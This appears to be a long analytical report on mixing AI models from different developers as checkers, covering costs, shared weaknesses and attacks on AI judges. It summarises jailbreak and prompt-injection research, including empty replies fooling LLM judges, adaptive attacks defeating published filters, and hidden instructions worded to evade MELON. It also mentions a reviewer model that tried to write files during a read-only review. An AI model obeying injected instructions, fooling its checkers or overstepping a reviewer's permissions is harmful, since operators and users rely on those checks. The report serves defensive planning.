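The balance between misses and false alarms can also shift when the supplier updates the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised four false alarms. The version may not explain the whole difference, because an older run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions and larger batches, missed 38 and raised six false alarms. Yang also found that Anthropic's service had answered 50 of 112 batches meant for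 Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, which is another reason to log the version behind each verdict.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Researchers already use language models widely as judges, to grade other models' answers, and a checker does a similar job. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges are too generous to models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how often two models choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

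similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and each question has four options. If they answer independently, they both choose the right answer 49% of the time and the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

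Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to a set of difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explained much of this, since the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. When they controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

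The marks can be misleading. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

The likely reason is that a judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself. If the travel company's assistant and its checker both wrongly treat a certain ticket as refundable, the checker will approve the refund. This is a reason to choose a checker from another model family. The experiment used ordinary exam answers, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. A checker might share the first model's factual errors and still detect when that model starts explaining how to make a weapon.

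### Inputs that mislead many judges

An attacker can also target the judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a model's reply, and asked whether the reply was right. The replies contained no answer at all. Some were a single punctuation mark, and others were a stock phrase of the kind that usually comes before a worked solution. Zhao and colleagues tried ten such replies on five sets of questions:

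| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% |

The same trivial replies fooled models from four developers, but often on different questions. GPT-4o accepted one stock phrase as an answer to 54% of school arithmetic problems, while Claude accepted it for 6%. On competition problems, GPT-4o accepted it 15% of the time and Claude 48%. Requiring both models to accept an answer should therefore have stopped most of these cases, which gives some support for mixing developers.

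Asking one model several times is a poor substitute, and it protected unreliably in one test. Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason first and then took a majority of five verdicts. The average for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 67% to 51%, but the average for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 13% to 40%. The test introduced reasoning and voting together, so the reasoning may have caused the rise.

Changing the judge's input also made a large difference. When Qwen2.5 72B compared the reply with the correct answer without seeing the question, the share of empty replies it accepted fell from 88% to zero on arithmetic problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. A checker that makes a narrow comparison, such as whether the refund matches the amount on the invoice, may be harder to fool than one that judges a whole conversation.

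Zhao and colleagues used replies not designed for any particular judge. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested deliberate prompt injections on five judges and counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed the verdict. The strongest attack worked 43% to 46% of the time on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, and 58% to 74% of the time on three smaller open-weight models. Attacks that worked on one of the two large models worked on the other 21% to 32% of the time. Among the open-weight models, the transfer rate was 51% to 63%.

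Maloyan and Namiot also tested committees of mixed models that decided by majority. Their strongest attack succeeded 27% of the time against five members and 19% against seven. The 27% is lower than the individual results would predict. If the five individually tested judges failed independently, the attack would fool at least three of them about 66% of the time. Perhaps the researchers didn't rebuild the attacks for each committee, or the committees had stronger members. They report individual results for only five models, so it is unclear which seven made up the larger committee. The result suggests that mixed committees are harder to fool with a given attack, but it doesn't show how one would fare against an attacker who has prepared for it.

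Other research suggests that judges share weaknesses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes how short phrases that researchers developed on small models also inflated the scores given by much larger judges. It also reports that judges are easier to mislead when they score one text than when they compare two. Approving a single action is more like scoring one text. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), the same combination of attack techniques was the most effective against each of the four judges tested.

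Images are also a risk when one model checks another, even though image jailbreaks rarely transfer between models. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that altered images developed on a small Qwen model could affect GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they acted as judges. The difference may be that shifting a judge's score is easier than making a model write a long forbidden answer.

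### Using transfer as a warning sign

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, from May 2026, describes a defense that benefits from jailbreaks transferring between models. A very small model receives each prompt before the main one does. Its answers are useless to the user, but if it starts writing something harmful, the prompt is probably a jailbreak.

The defense works in four steps:

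1. A draft model with about 130 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the main model, writes 20 short replies to the prompt.
2. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, reads the prompt with each reply and labels the pair safe or unsafe. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a warning.
3. If more than 15% of the replies raise a warning, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the request.
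4. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the main model.

This check can work even when an attack doesn't transfer reliably. Ordinary prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts were strong evidence of an attack.

Showing the guard model the drafts reduced the share of attacks that got through by an average of 32% compared with showing the same guard only the prompt, and by 17% compared with showing it the main model's finished answer. The results varied widely between attacks and target models. The system also detected attacks much sooner than a guard that waits for the main model. In one test, detection took under a second instead of 102 seconds.

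The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the guard alone. Those prompts came from a general benchmark of writing and reasoning tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how the system would handle harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a locksmith asking about locks.

The defense is weak against attacks that work on the main model but not on the draft model. It helped less against attacks that transfer less. One of the two draft models reduced failures by 57% for strings of the kind that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, but by only 8% for AutoDAN, whose prompts tend to be specific to one model. An attacker could also write instructions that a tiny model can't follow, such as a long puzzle or an encrypted message, so that its drafts would be harmless nonsense.

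The researchers argue that such an attack is hard to design, because an automated search would have to optimise one prompt for two models that split text into tokens differently. They didn't run the attack. Their argument is reasonable for searches that adjust a string token by token, but someone writing a role-play in plain English doesn't need to know how either model splits it into tokens.

### What happens when attackers adapt

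Defenses tested only on old attacks have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers chose methods to suit each defense, generally trying an attack, observing the response, and using the result to improve the next attempt. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

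Four of the 12 were filters, the closest match to having one model check another. Attacks beat three of them, including Google's Model Armor protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 90% of the time, and beat the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues report that stacking several filters didn't solve the problem, although they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

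Another defense, MELON, is closer to a cross-check. It runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent tries to take the same actions in both runs, the instructions must have come from the material it was reading. An automated attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. A version designed with knowledge of how it worked succeeded 95% of the time, by wording the hidden instructions so that they applied only in the real run. An attacker could try something similar on two developers' models that read the same email, giving the assistant one instruction and the reviewer another, which is a further reason to keep the email from the reviewer.

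None of the 12 defenses used a large general-purpose model from a second developer as the checker, so these rates don't apply directly to that setup. The automated attack on the filters also had the advantage of seeing each filter's confidence score, which operators can hide from real attackers. Operators can slow attackers down by giving the same refusal message whichever model objected and by limiting how often one account can try again, but these steps may not stop a skilled attacker. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defense they were given. On a selected set of cases, they succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

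### A second developer's model or a dedicated guard

An operator who wants a checker could buy a general-purpose model from a second developer or use a guard model from the developer whose model it already uses. None of these studies compares the two on the same jailbreaks, so the choice rests on indirect evidence.

Training a model for one job can help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to grade answers, including 20,000 examples that had an opening but no solution, and the share of empty replies it accepted fell from 13% to 0.1%. But General-Verifier, another model trained to grade answers, accepted one of the empty replies on 87% of competition problems. Specialist training seems to work best against the failures its developers anticipated. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results fit this pattern. Their guard model stopped nearly all attacks of one kind but did much worse on another.

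A general model from a second developer can often understand disguised or encoded requests that a small guard model can't. But an attacker can exploit the general model's training to follow instructions.

As with partners B and C earlier, the stronger candidate may not be the better choice. Suppose the main model fails on 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the operator has adjusted both candidates so that they wrongly block 2% of harmless requests. With invented results:

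| | Same developer's guard | Second developer's general model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of all 1,000 | 900 | 850 |
| Attacks caught, out of the 100 that beat the main model | 55 | 70 |
| Attacks that get through both | 45 | 30 |

The guard catches more attacks overall, but the general model catches more of those that the main model lets through. Yang found a real example of this among the fixed rules. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every newly caught action had already been stopped by at least one model in each group of three, so the extra rules added nothing to the combined system.

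### Products that review another developer's work

In 2026, programmers could have one developer's model review the work of another's. OpenAI offers a plugin that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, call OpenAI's Codex to review its code. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, describe a similar feature in OpenTerminalAgent, a program that runs coding agents from several companies. That feature is meant to find mistakes in the work, not to defend against attackers.

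In a pilot with 20 coding tasks, the reviewer found at least one important problem in eight. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Codex found such problems in six of ten answers by Claude, and Claude found them in two of ten by Codex. The tasks differed and a Claude model decided which problems were important, so this is weak evidence about which company's model reviews better.

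The review in OpenTerminalAgent arrives after the user has received the answer, and it can't block anything. That is fine for catching bugs, since the programmer can fix the code afterwards. But a security check has to finish before the agent sends an email or makes a payment.

Xu and Chen's account of their own software errors is more useful to someone building such a check. In one version, the program could send the reviewer as little as 1% of the text and record the review as complete when the reviewer found no problems. In another, it accepted a verdict from a reviewer process that had crashed. In a security system, either error would let an attack through without any model being fooled. An attacker might deliberately cause the first error by making a document so long that the harmful part is cut off before it reaches the checker. The operator should therefore confirm that the checker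 received the whole text, and block the action if the check fails or times out.

The reviewer also shouldn't be able to change anything itself. When Xu and Chen told Codex to write files during a review, it tried in all five trials, and only its read-only setting stopped it. They gave Claude no tools for writing files, so it couldn't try.

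## Counting the added attack surface and cost

Adding a second developer's model also adds an account, a set of secret keys and another company that receives customers' messages. A test of whether the models fail together doesn't cover these additions, so an operator has to count them separately.

### Keys and the software that holds them

An operator reaches each developer's models with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Someone who steals a key can send requests at the operator's expense and bypass any router, checker or system prompt the operator has set up, leaving only the developer's own filters in place. An operator that uses three developers has at least three keys to store and replace, and usually more, since test and live systems should have separate keys.

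Many operators who mix models also run a gateway, a program that accepts every request in one format, forwards it to the right developer, and keeps the keys, logs and spending limits in one place. The security company Trend Micro warns that this concentration of keys makes gateways valuable targets.

LiteLLM, a popular free gateway, suffered two such attacks in 2026. On 24 March, attackers published two poisoned versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), they got in because LiteLLM's build system had automatically installed a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. The poisoned releases collected cloud logins, database passwords, keys to other computers and the files in which programmers usually keep API keys, then sent everything to an address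 that resembled LiteLLM's own.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a mistake by the attackers exposed their malware. The malware ran whenever Python started and also started Python itself, so copies multiplied until they crashed an engineer's machine. FutureSearch used LiteLLM to reach many providers' models, but in this case a code editor plugin had installed the new version without anyone choosing it.

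Estimates of the damage vary. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours, while Willison (2026) relays a count of about 47,000 in 46 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, but called the figure a reconstruction that still needed independent checking.

The second attack targeted AI accounts more directly. In May, LiteLLM staff accidentally published a file containing a master key to an internal tool, then removed the file but never revoked the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that an attacker used the key in October to take control of the company's code repositories, searched its internal systems mainly for keys to AI models, and published another poisoned version on 21 October. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer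 and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that this version also copied the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. One infected gateway could therefore expose the keys for every developer its owner used.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports roughly 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

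A gateway can therefore undo some of the independence gained by mixing models. Two models may fail on entirely different jailbreaks, but an attacker who controls the gateway gets the keys to both and can probably switch off the cross-check. How much of this risk comes from mixing depends on what the operator would run otherwise. Some operators with a single developer already use a gateway to log requests or cap spending, and for them a second developer only adds keys to an existing store. An operator can also mix models without a gateway by writing its own connection to each developer.

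PyPI recommends fixing the exact version of each package and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Both sets of poisoned releases were off PyPI within about two and a half hours, so a three-day wait would have kept them out. But waiting also delays security fixes. A week before the October attack, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported separate flaws in LiteLLM and advised users to patch immediately. Operators need to exempt security fixes from the wait and have someone decide which releases qualify.

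### Customer data at more companies

Every developer that handles a request receives its text. Under random routing between two developers, each gets about half of the requests, but a customer who sends ten requests has a 99.8% chance of sending at least one to each developer. Assigning each customer a fixed model avoids this. A vote among models from three developers sends every request to all three companies.

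Suppose each developer has a hypothetical 1% chance per year of leaking the requests it stores. Using one developer then carries a 1% chance of exposing every request. Routing requests randomly between two developers carries about a 2% chance of exposing about half of them. The expected number of exposed requests is the same, but either half would include requests from nearly all the regular customers. If models from three developers vote on each request, all three developers receive every request, so the chance of exposing everything is about 3%.

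The operator also has to check each company's terms. Google, for example, promises not to use content from its paid service to improve its products. The three largest developers each charge 10% more for regional processing, which Anthropic offers only for the United States. A checker that reads only a proposed action, such as a refund, receives much less customer data than one that reads the whole conversation.

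### Instructions, tools and updates

Two models can interpret the same system prompt differently. If the prompt forbids discussing other customers' accounts, one model might refuse a question about a joint account while another answers it. The operator may then have to maintain two versions of the prompt, and could easily correct one without correcting the other.

Tools cause similar trouble because developers describe them to their models in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, its service automatically adds 286 tokens of instructions for Opus 5.5 when a request includes tools, and its standard set of browser tools takes about 6,600 tokens to describe. An agent on another developer's model would work from different text, even if both agents had the same permissions. A gateway that translates between formats can also introduce errors. If it presented the contents of a web page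 as the user's words, a prompt injection on that page would be more likely to succeed.

Developers also release new versions on separate schedules, and in November 2026 OpenAI was selling models numbered GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 side by side. Whenever an operator moves to a new version, it needs to test that model alone and again with each of the others. If an operator uses k models and each changes u times a year, the yearly work is

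tests of single models = k × u

tests of pairs = k × (k − 1) × u

If each model changes four times a year, one model needs four tests a year. Two models need eight single-model tests and eight pair tests, and three need 12 single-model tests and 24 pair tests.

### A monthly bill for one million requests

Assume that each request has 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, including any reasoning the model writes before its reply. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a million requests cost

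2,000 × $4 + 500 × $20 = $18,000

The other designs use three more models. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. When Luna is used as a checker, its input is the request, the reply and 500 tokens of its own instructions, and its output is a 50-token verdict.

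The figures for staff time are guesses. The table uses five working days to test a model and two to test a pair, at $800 a day, with four updates a year for each model.

| Design | Models | Testing | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | $18,000 | $1,333 | $19,333 |
| Half on Opus 5.5, half on Gemini 4 Neon | $15,750 | $3,733 | $19,483 |
| Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna as checker | $18,325 | $3,733 | $22,058 |
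| Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol voting | $40,500 | $7,200 | $47,700 |

Routing saves $2,250 in model charges, but the extra testing uses up the saving. The saving doesn't really come from mixing, since running everything on Neon would cost only $13,500. The checker adds $325 in model charges and $2,400 in testing, so an operator who looked only at the price lists would miss most of its cost. At ten million requests a month, the checker's model charges would rise to $3,250, while the testing cost would stay the same.

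Voting is expensive because each of the three models writes a full answer. If Opus wrote the answer and the other two only approved or rejected it, using the same token counts as the Luna check, the model charges would fall to $34,250.

Several things could change these figures a lot:

- **Reasoning.** Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting wrote 260 million tokens to complete a set of benchmarks, against a median of 88 million for comparable models. Tripling the output in the example would raise the cost of Opus alone from $18,000 to $38,000.
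- **Token counts.** eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* relays a warning from Anthropic that its newer models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than older ones. Counts can also differ between developers, so an operator should compare the bills for the same text as well as the prices per token.
- **Price changes.** Google's introductory offer on Gemini 4 Carbon ended on 30 November, which doubled the price to $4 and $20 overnight. An operator who had chosen Carbon for its half of the traffic because it was cheap would have lost the saving.
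- **Repeated text.** Developers give large discounts when a model rereads text it has recently processed, such as a long system prompt. Rereading a conversation of 20,000 tokens costs $0.004 on Opus 5.5. If a router moves the conversation to Neon, the first reading there costs $0.06, or 15 times as much.

Delay is harder to price. Suppose a model takes two seconds to start a reply and another ten to finish it, and a checker then needs one second. The whole reply arrives only one second later than it would without the check, but if the operator holds it back until the check is done, the customer waits 13 seconds for the first word instead of two. A refund has no first word to show early, so the check delays it by only one second.

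A random router adds almost no delay. A majority vote has to wait for at least two models to finish, and for all three if the first two disagree. That wait can be long with reasoning models. *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* (Voss, 2026) reports that Neon takes about 57 seconds to produce its first token on the highest thinking setting.

### Spending the same money with one developer

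Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs the same as GPT-6 Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. An operator using Opus could therefore have Haiku check its work for the same $325, without needing a second account. Since the prices are equal, the choice depends on which checker catches more of the attacks that succeed against Opus. In Yang's study of agents' actions, a checker from another developer did only slightly better than one from the same developer.

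An operator willing to spend more could buy a stronger main model. Moving everything from Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 would add $18,000 a month, compared with $22,500 in extra model charges for the three-way vote. The move makes sense only if the operator's own tests show that Fable resists the relevant attacks better.

Developers also build dedicated classifiers. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained to recognise requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the computing cost and 0.38 percentage points to the share of real traffic refused. At those rates, about 3,800 more of the million requests would be refused, and the $18,000 bill would rise by about $4,300 if the developer charged customers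 for the overhead.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that runs a light check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier. This cut computation 40-fold compared with Anthropic's earlier classifier design, which ran the full classifier on every exchange. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million, whereas a second supplier's checker with a 2% false refusal rate would block 20,000.

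These are the developer's own measurements, and they cover a narrow set of harms. Classifiers for weapons questions won't stop a bank's chatbot from giving medical advice or an agent from forwarding invoices. Operators may also be unable to buy more of this protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model already comes with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. Extra money is probably better spent on the operator's own rules and on testing. The $28,000 a month that the three-way vote adds would pay for about 35 days of a tester's time.

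### Whether a second developer pays

The monthly value of adding a second developer is

net benefit = harm avoided − harm from new incidents − cost of false refusals − extra running costs

When both models must approve a request, the harm avoided is

attacks × (failure rate of the first model − joint failure rate) × loss per successful attack

Take the design with Luna as checker, and suppose the operator faces 1,000 attacks a month. Opus alone would fail on 100 of them, and Luna would miss 40 of those, so the checker prevents 60 successful attacks. On the other side of the sum are:

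- $2,725 in extra running costs
- $5,000 for false refusals, if Luna wrongly blocks 2% of a million harmless requests and each one costs $0.25 in lost business or staff time
- $417 for new incidents, if the gateway adds a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 loss

These costs total $8,142, so the checker pays for itself if the average successful attack costs more than about $136. It is worth buying for an operator protecting $1,000 refunds. For a chatbot whose jailbreaks mostly produce embarrassing screenshots, the decision depends on how much money each screenshot costs the operator. Reducing false refusals from 2% to 0.2% would lower the threshold to about $61, more than eliminating all testing costs would.

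If the operator simply divides traffic between the models and the second is weaker than the first, more attacks succeed, so the split adds harm even before counting its costs. It is then worthwhile only if it saves enough elsewhere, or if losing the whole service at once would be far worse than losing half of it on two separate occasions.

Comparing a second developer's checker with no checker also overstates its benefit. The fairer comparison is with a checker from the developer the operator already uses. If the two checkers cost the same to run and test and wrongly block equally many requests, the main added cost is the $417 for new incidents. In Yang's results, the second developer's model stopped four more of 560 dangerous actions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an operator facing 560 such actions a month, stopping each of those four would have to be worth more than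 $104 to justify the added cost.

The inputs vary greatly in quality:

| Input | Where it comes from | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Token prices | Developers' price lists | Known, but can change within weeks |
| Tokens per request | The operator's logs | Measured after a short trial |
| False refusals | A test on the operator's ordinary requests | Measured |
| Joint failure rate | The operator's own attack tests | Measured for those attacks, a guess for new ones |
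| Testing time | Records of the first few rounds | A guess until then |
| Number of real attacks | Logs and reports from users | Mostly a guess, since successful attacks may go unnoticed |
| Loss per successful attack | Past incidents | Fairly good for payments, a guess for reputation or physical harm |
| Chance of a gateway compromise | Published incidents | A guess |

The guesses matter most for rare, serious harms. An operator can work out how large each guess would have to be to reverse the decision. For the gateway in the Luna example, with a loss of $1,000 per successful attack, the yearly chance of a $500,000 compromise would have to exceed 100% before the checker cost more than it saved. With a loss of $150 per attack, a chance of about 3% would be enough. LiteLLM's two compromises in one year make 3% plausible for a careless user, but nobody has published the share of its users who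 lost anything.

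## Planning for a model withdrawn after a jailbreak

The calculation for adding a second developer's model left out one possible benefit, which is keeping a service running when the usual model becomes unavailable. Outages are the familiar cause, but in June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most capable models because researchers at another company had jailbroken one of them. This affected customers whether or not anyone had attacked their own systems.

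### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. The main events come from Anthropic's announcements, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Schiff:

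| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells the White House that its researchers have jailbroken the new model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The government's order reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Customers lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations |
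| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

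An administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Scoop*, June 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the concern that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models and use them for cyberattacks (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). White House adviser David Sacks said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused (Fortune, *How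 a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

Anthropic called the flaw minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capability. Later tests supported this, with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, finding the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

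Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed with it. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release, and it hardly mattered to them who was right. The model had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak for it. An operator therefore can't assume that the model hardest to jailbreak is the least likely to be withdrawn. The government may worry most about the most capable models, which often have the best safeguards.

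Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might make withdrawals more predictable, but the government doesn't have to follow it.

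### What customers did

GitHub removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on the day of the order. According to GitHub (2026), Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available in Copilot. Xiong, who was testing Fable 5 that weekend, learned of the withdrawal when a prompt to change model appeared mid-task. SAP had recently chosen Claude as the main reasoning model for its business assistant, Joule. SAPinsider's *US Directive Suspends Anthropic Models, Spotlighting Supply-Chain Risk for SAP Joule* explains that Joule had no outage because it ran on other versions of Claude.

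In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Al Carns, a British member of parliament, says hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Anyone using it did lose access, but few organisations can have come to depend on it in three days. Losing a model that had been in daily use for a year would be much worse.

Many businesses already used more than one AI supplier. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that in May, 52% of its finance-software customers that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Marchandon's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* reports that Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software company ChapsVision told Reuters they already mixed American, Chinese and European models. ChapsVision called backups essential in case a provider cuts off access. But a company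 that pays two suppliers may still lack a tested substitute. Half its staff might use one supplier's chatbot and half the other's, with no plan for moving a customer-facing agent from one supplier to the other.

The suspension doesn't seem to have driven many customers away. In July, 43.5% of US businesses were paying Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points from June, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens those businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month back, so most of their work had been running on other models.

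### What a second developer's model would have added

Most customers didn't need a model from a second developer to keep working in June. They could switch to Opus 4.8 with the same account and tool format, and probably with few changes to their system prompts. *First Take*, from the research company Gartner, called the episode proof that relying on a single model is "a fatal liability". That is a fair argument for having a second model, but a weaker one for getting it from another developer.

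A second developer helps if the first company's entire service goes down or its older models aren't good enough for the work, but it doesn't necessarily offer a safer model. GPT-5.5 was an obvious replacement for Fable 5, and by Anthropic's account it could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version. A customer who moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 may well have ended up with a model that was easier to jailbreak.

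A broader order could also have removed both. An order withdrawing every model that could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do would have covered GPT-5.5 and all the Claude models Anthropic tested. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo, four members of Congress asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether other developers would receive similar orders.

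Officials seem to have intended a narrower rule. One told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that anything at its level or above would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. OpenAI restricted the model on 26 June, and the government had lifted that limit by 8 July, according to Axios' July *Scoop* (2026). Nobody lost a model they were already using, but anyone hoping to replace Fable 5 with OpenAI's newest model would have had to wait. Kessler has since said that companies know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

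The chance of losing both the main model and its substitute is

chance of losing both = chance of losing the main model × share of those withdrawals that also remove the substitute

That share plays the same part as a transfer rate. If the main model has an invented 4% chance of withdrawal in a year, and a quarter of withdrawals would also remove the substitute, the chance of losing both this way is 1%. Nobody has enough cases to estimate the share, but an operator can work through the kinds of event that might happen:

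| Event | Older model, same developer | Leading model, second developer | Open-weight model on the operator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against one model | Available | Available | Available |
| Order against all models above a certain capability | Probably available | Withdrawn | Probably available |
| Developer's whole service unavailable | Lost | Available | Available |
| Order against every model with a common capability | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Still runs, but using it may be illegal |

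An open-weight model does best in this table because nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. It can also be cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). But the most capable open models are Chinese, and the US government might stop American companies from using them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*). Kahn also notes that anyone with a model's parameters can find a way past its trained-in safeguards, so the operator would need to add its own filters.

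### Why a standby model adds less exposure than a split

A model kept in reserve faces attackers only while it is in use. Take models A and B from the earlier example, which fail on 10% and 20% of attacks. If A is unavailable for 18 days in a year and B handles everything during that time, the average success rate for the year is

(347 × 10% + 18 × 20%) ÷ 365 = 10.5%

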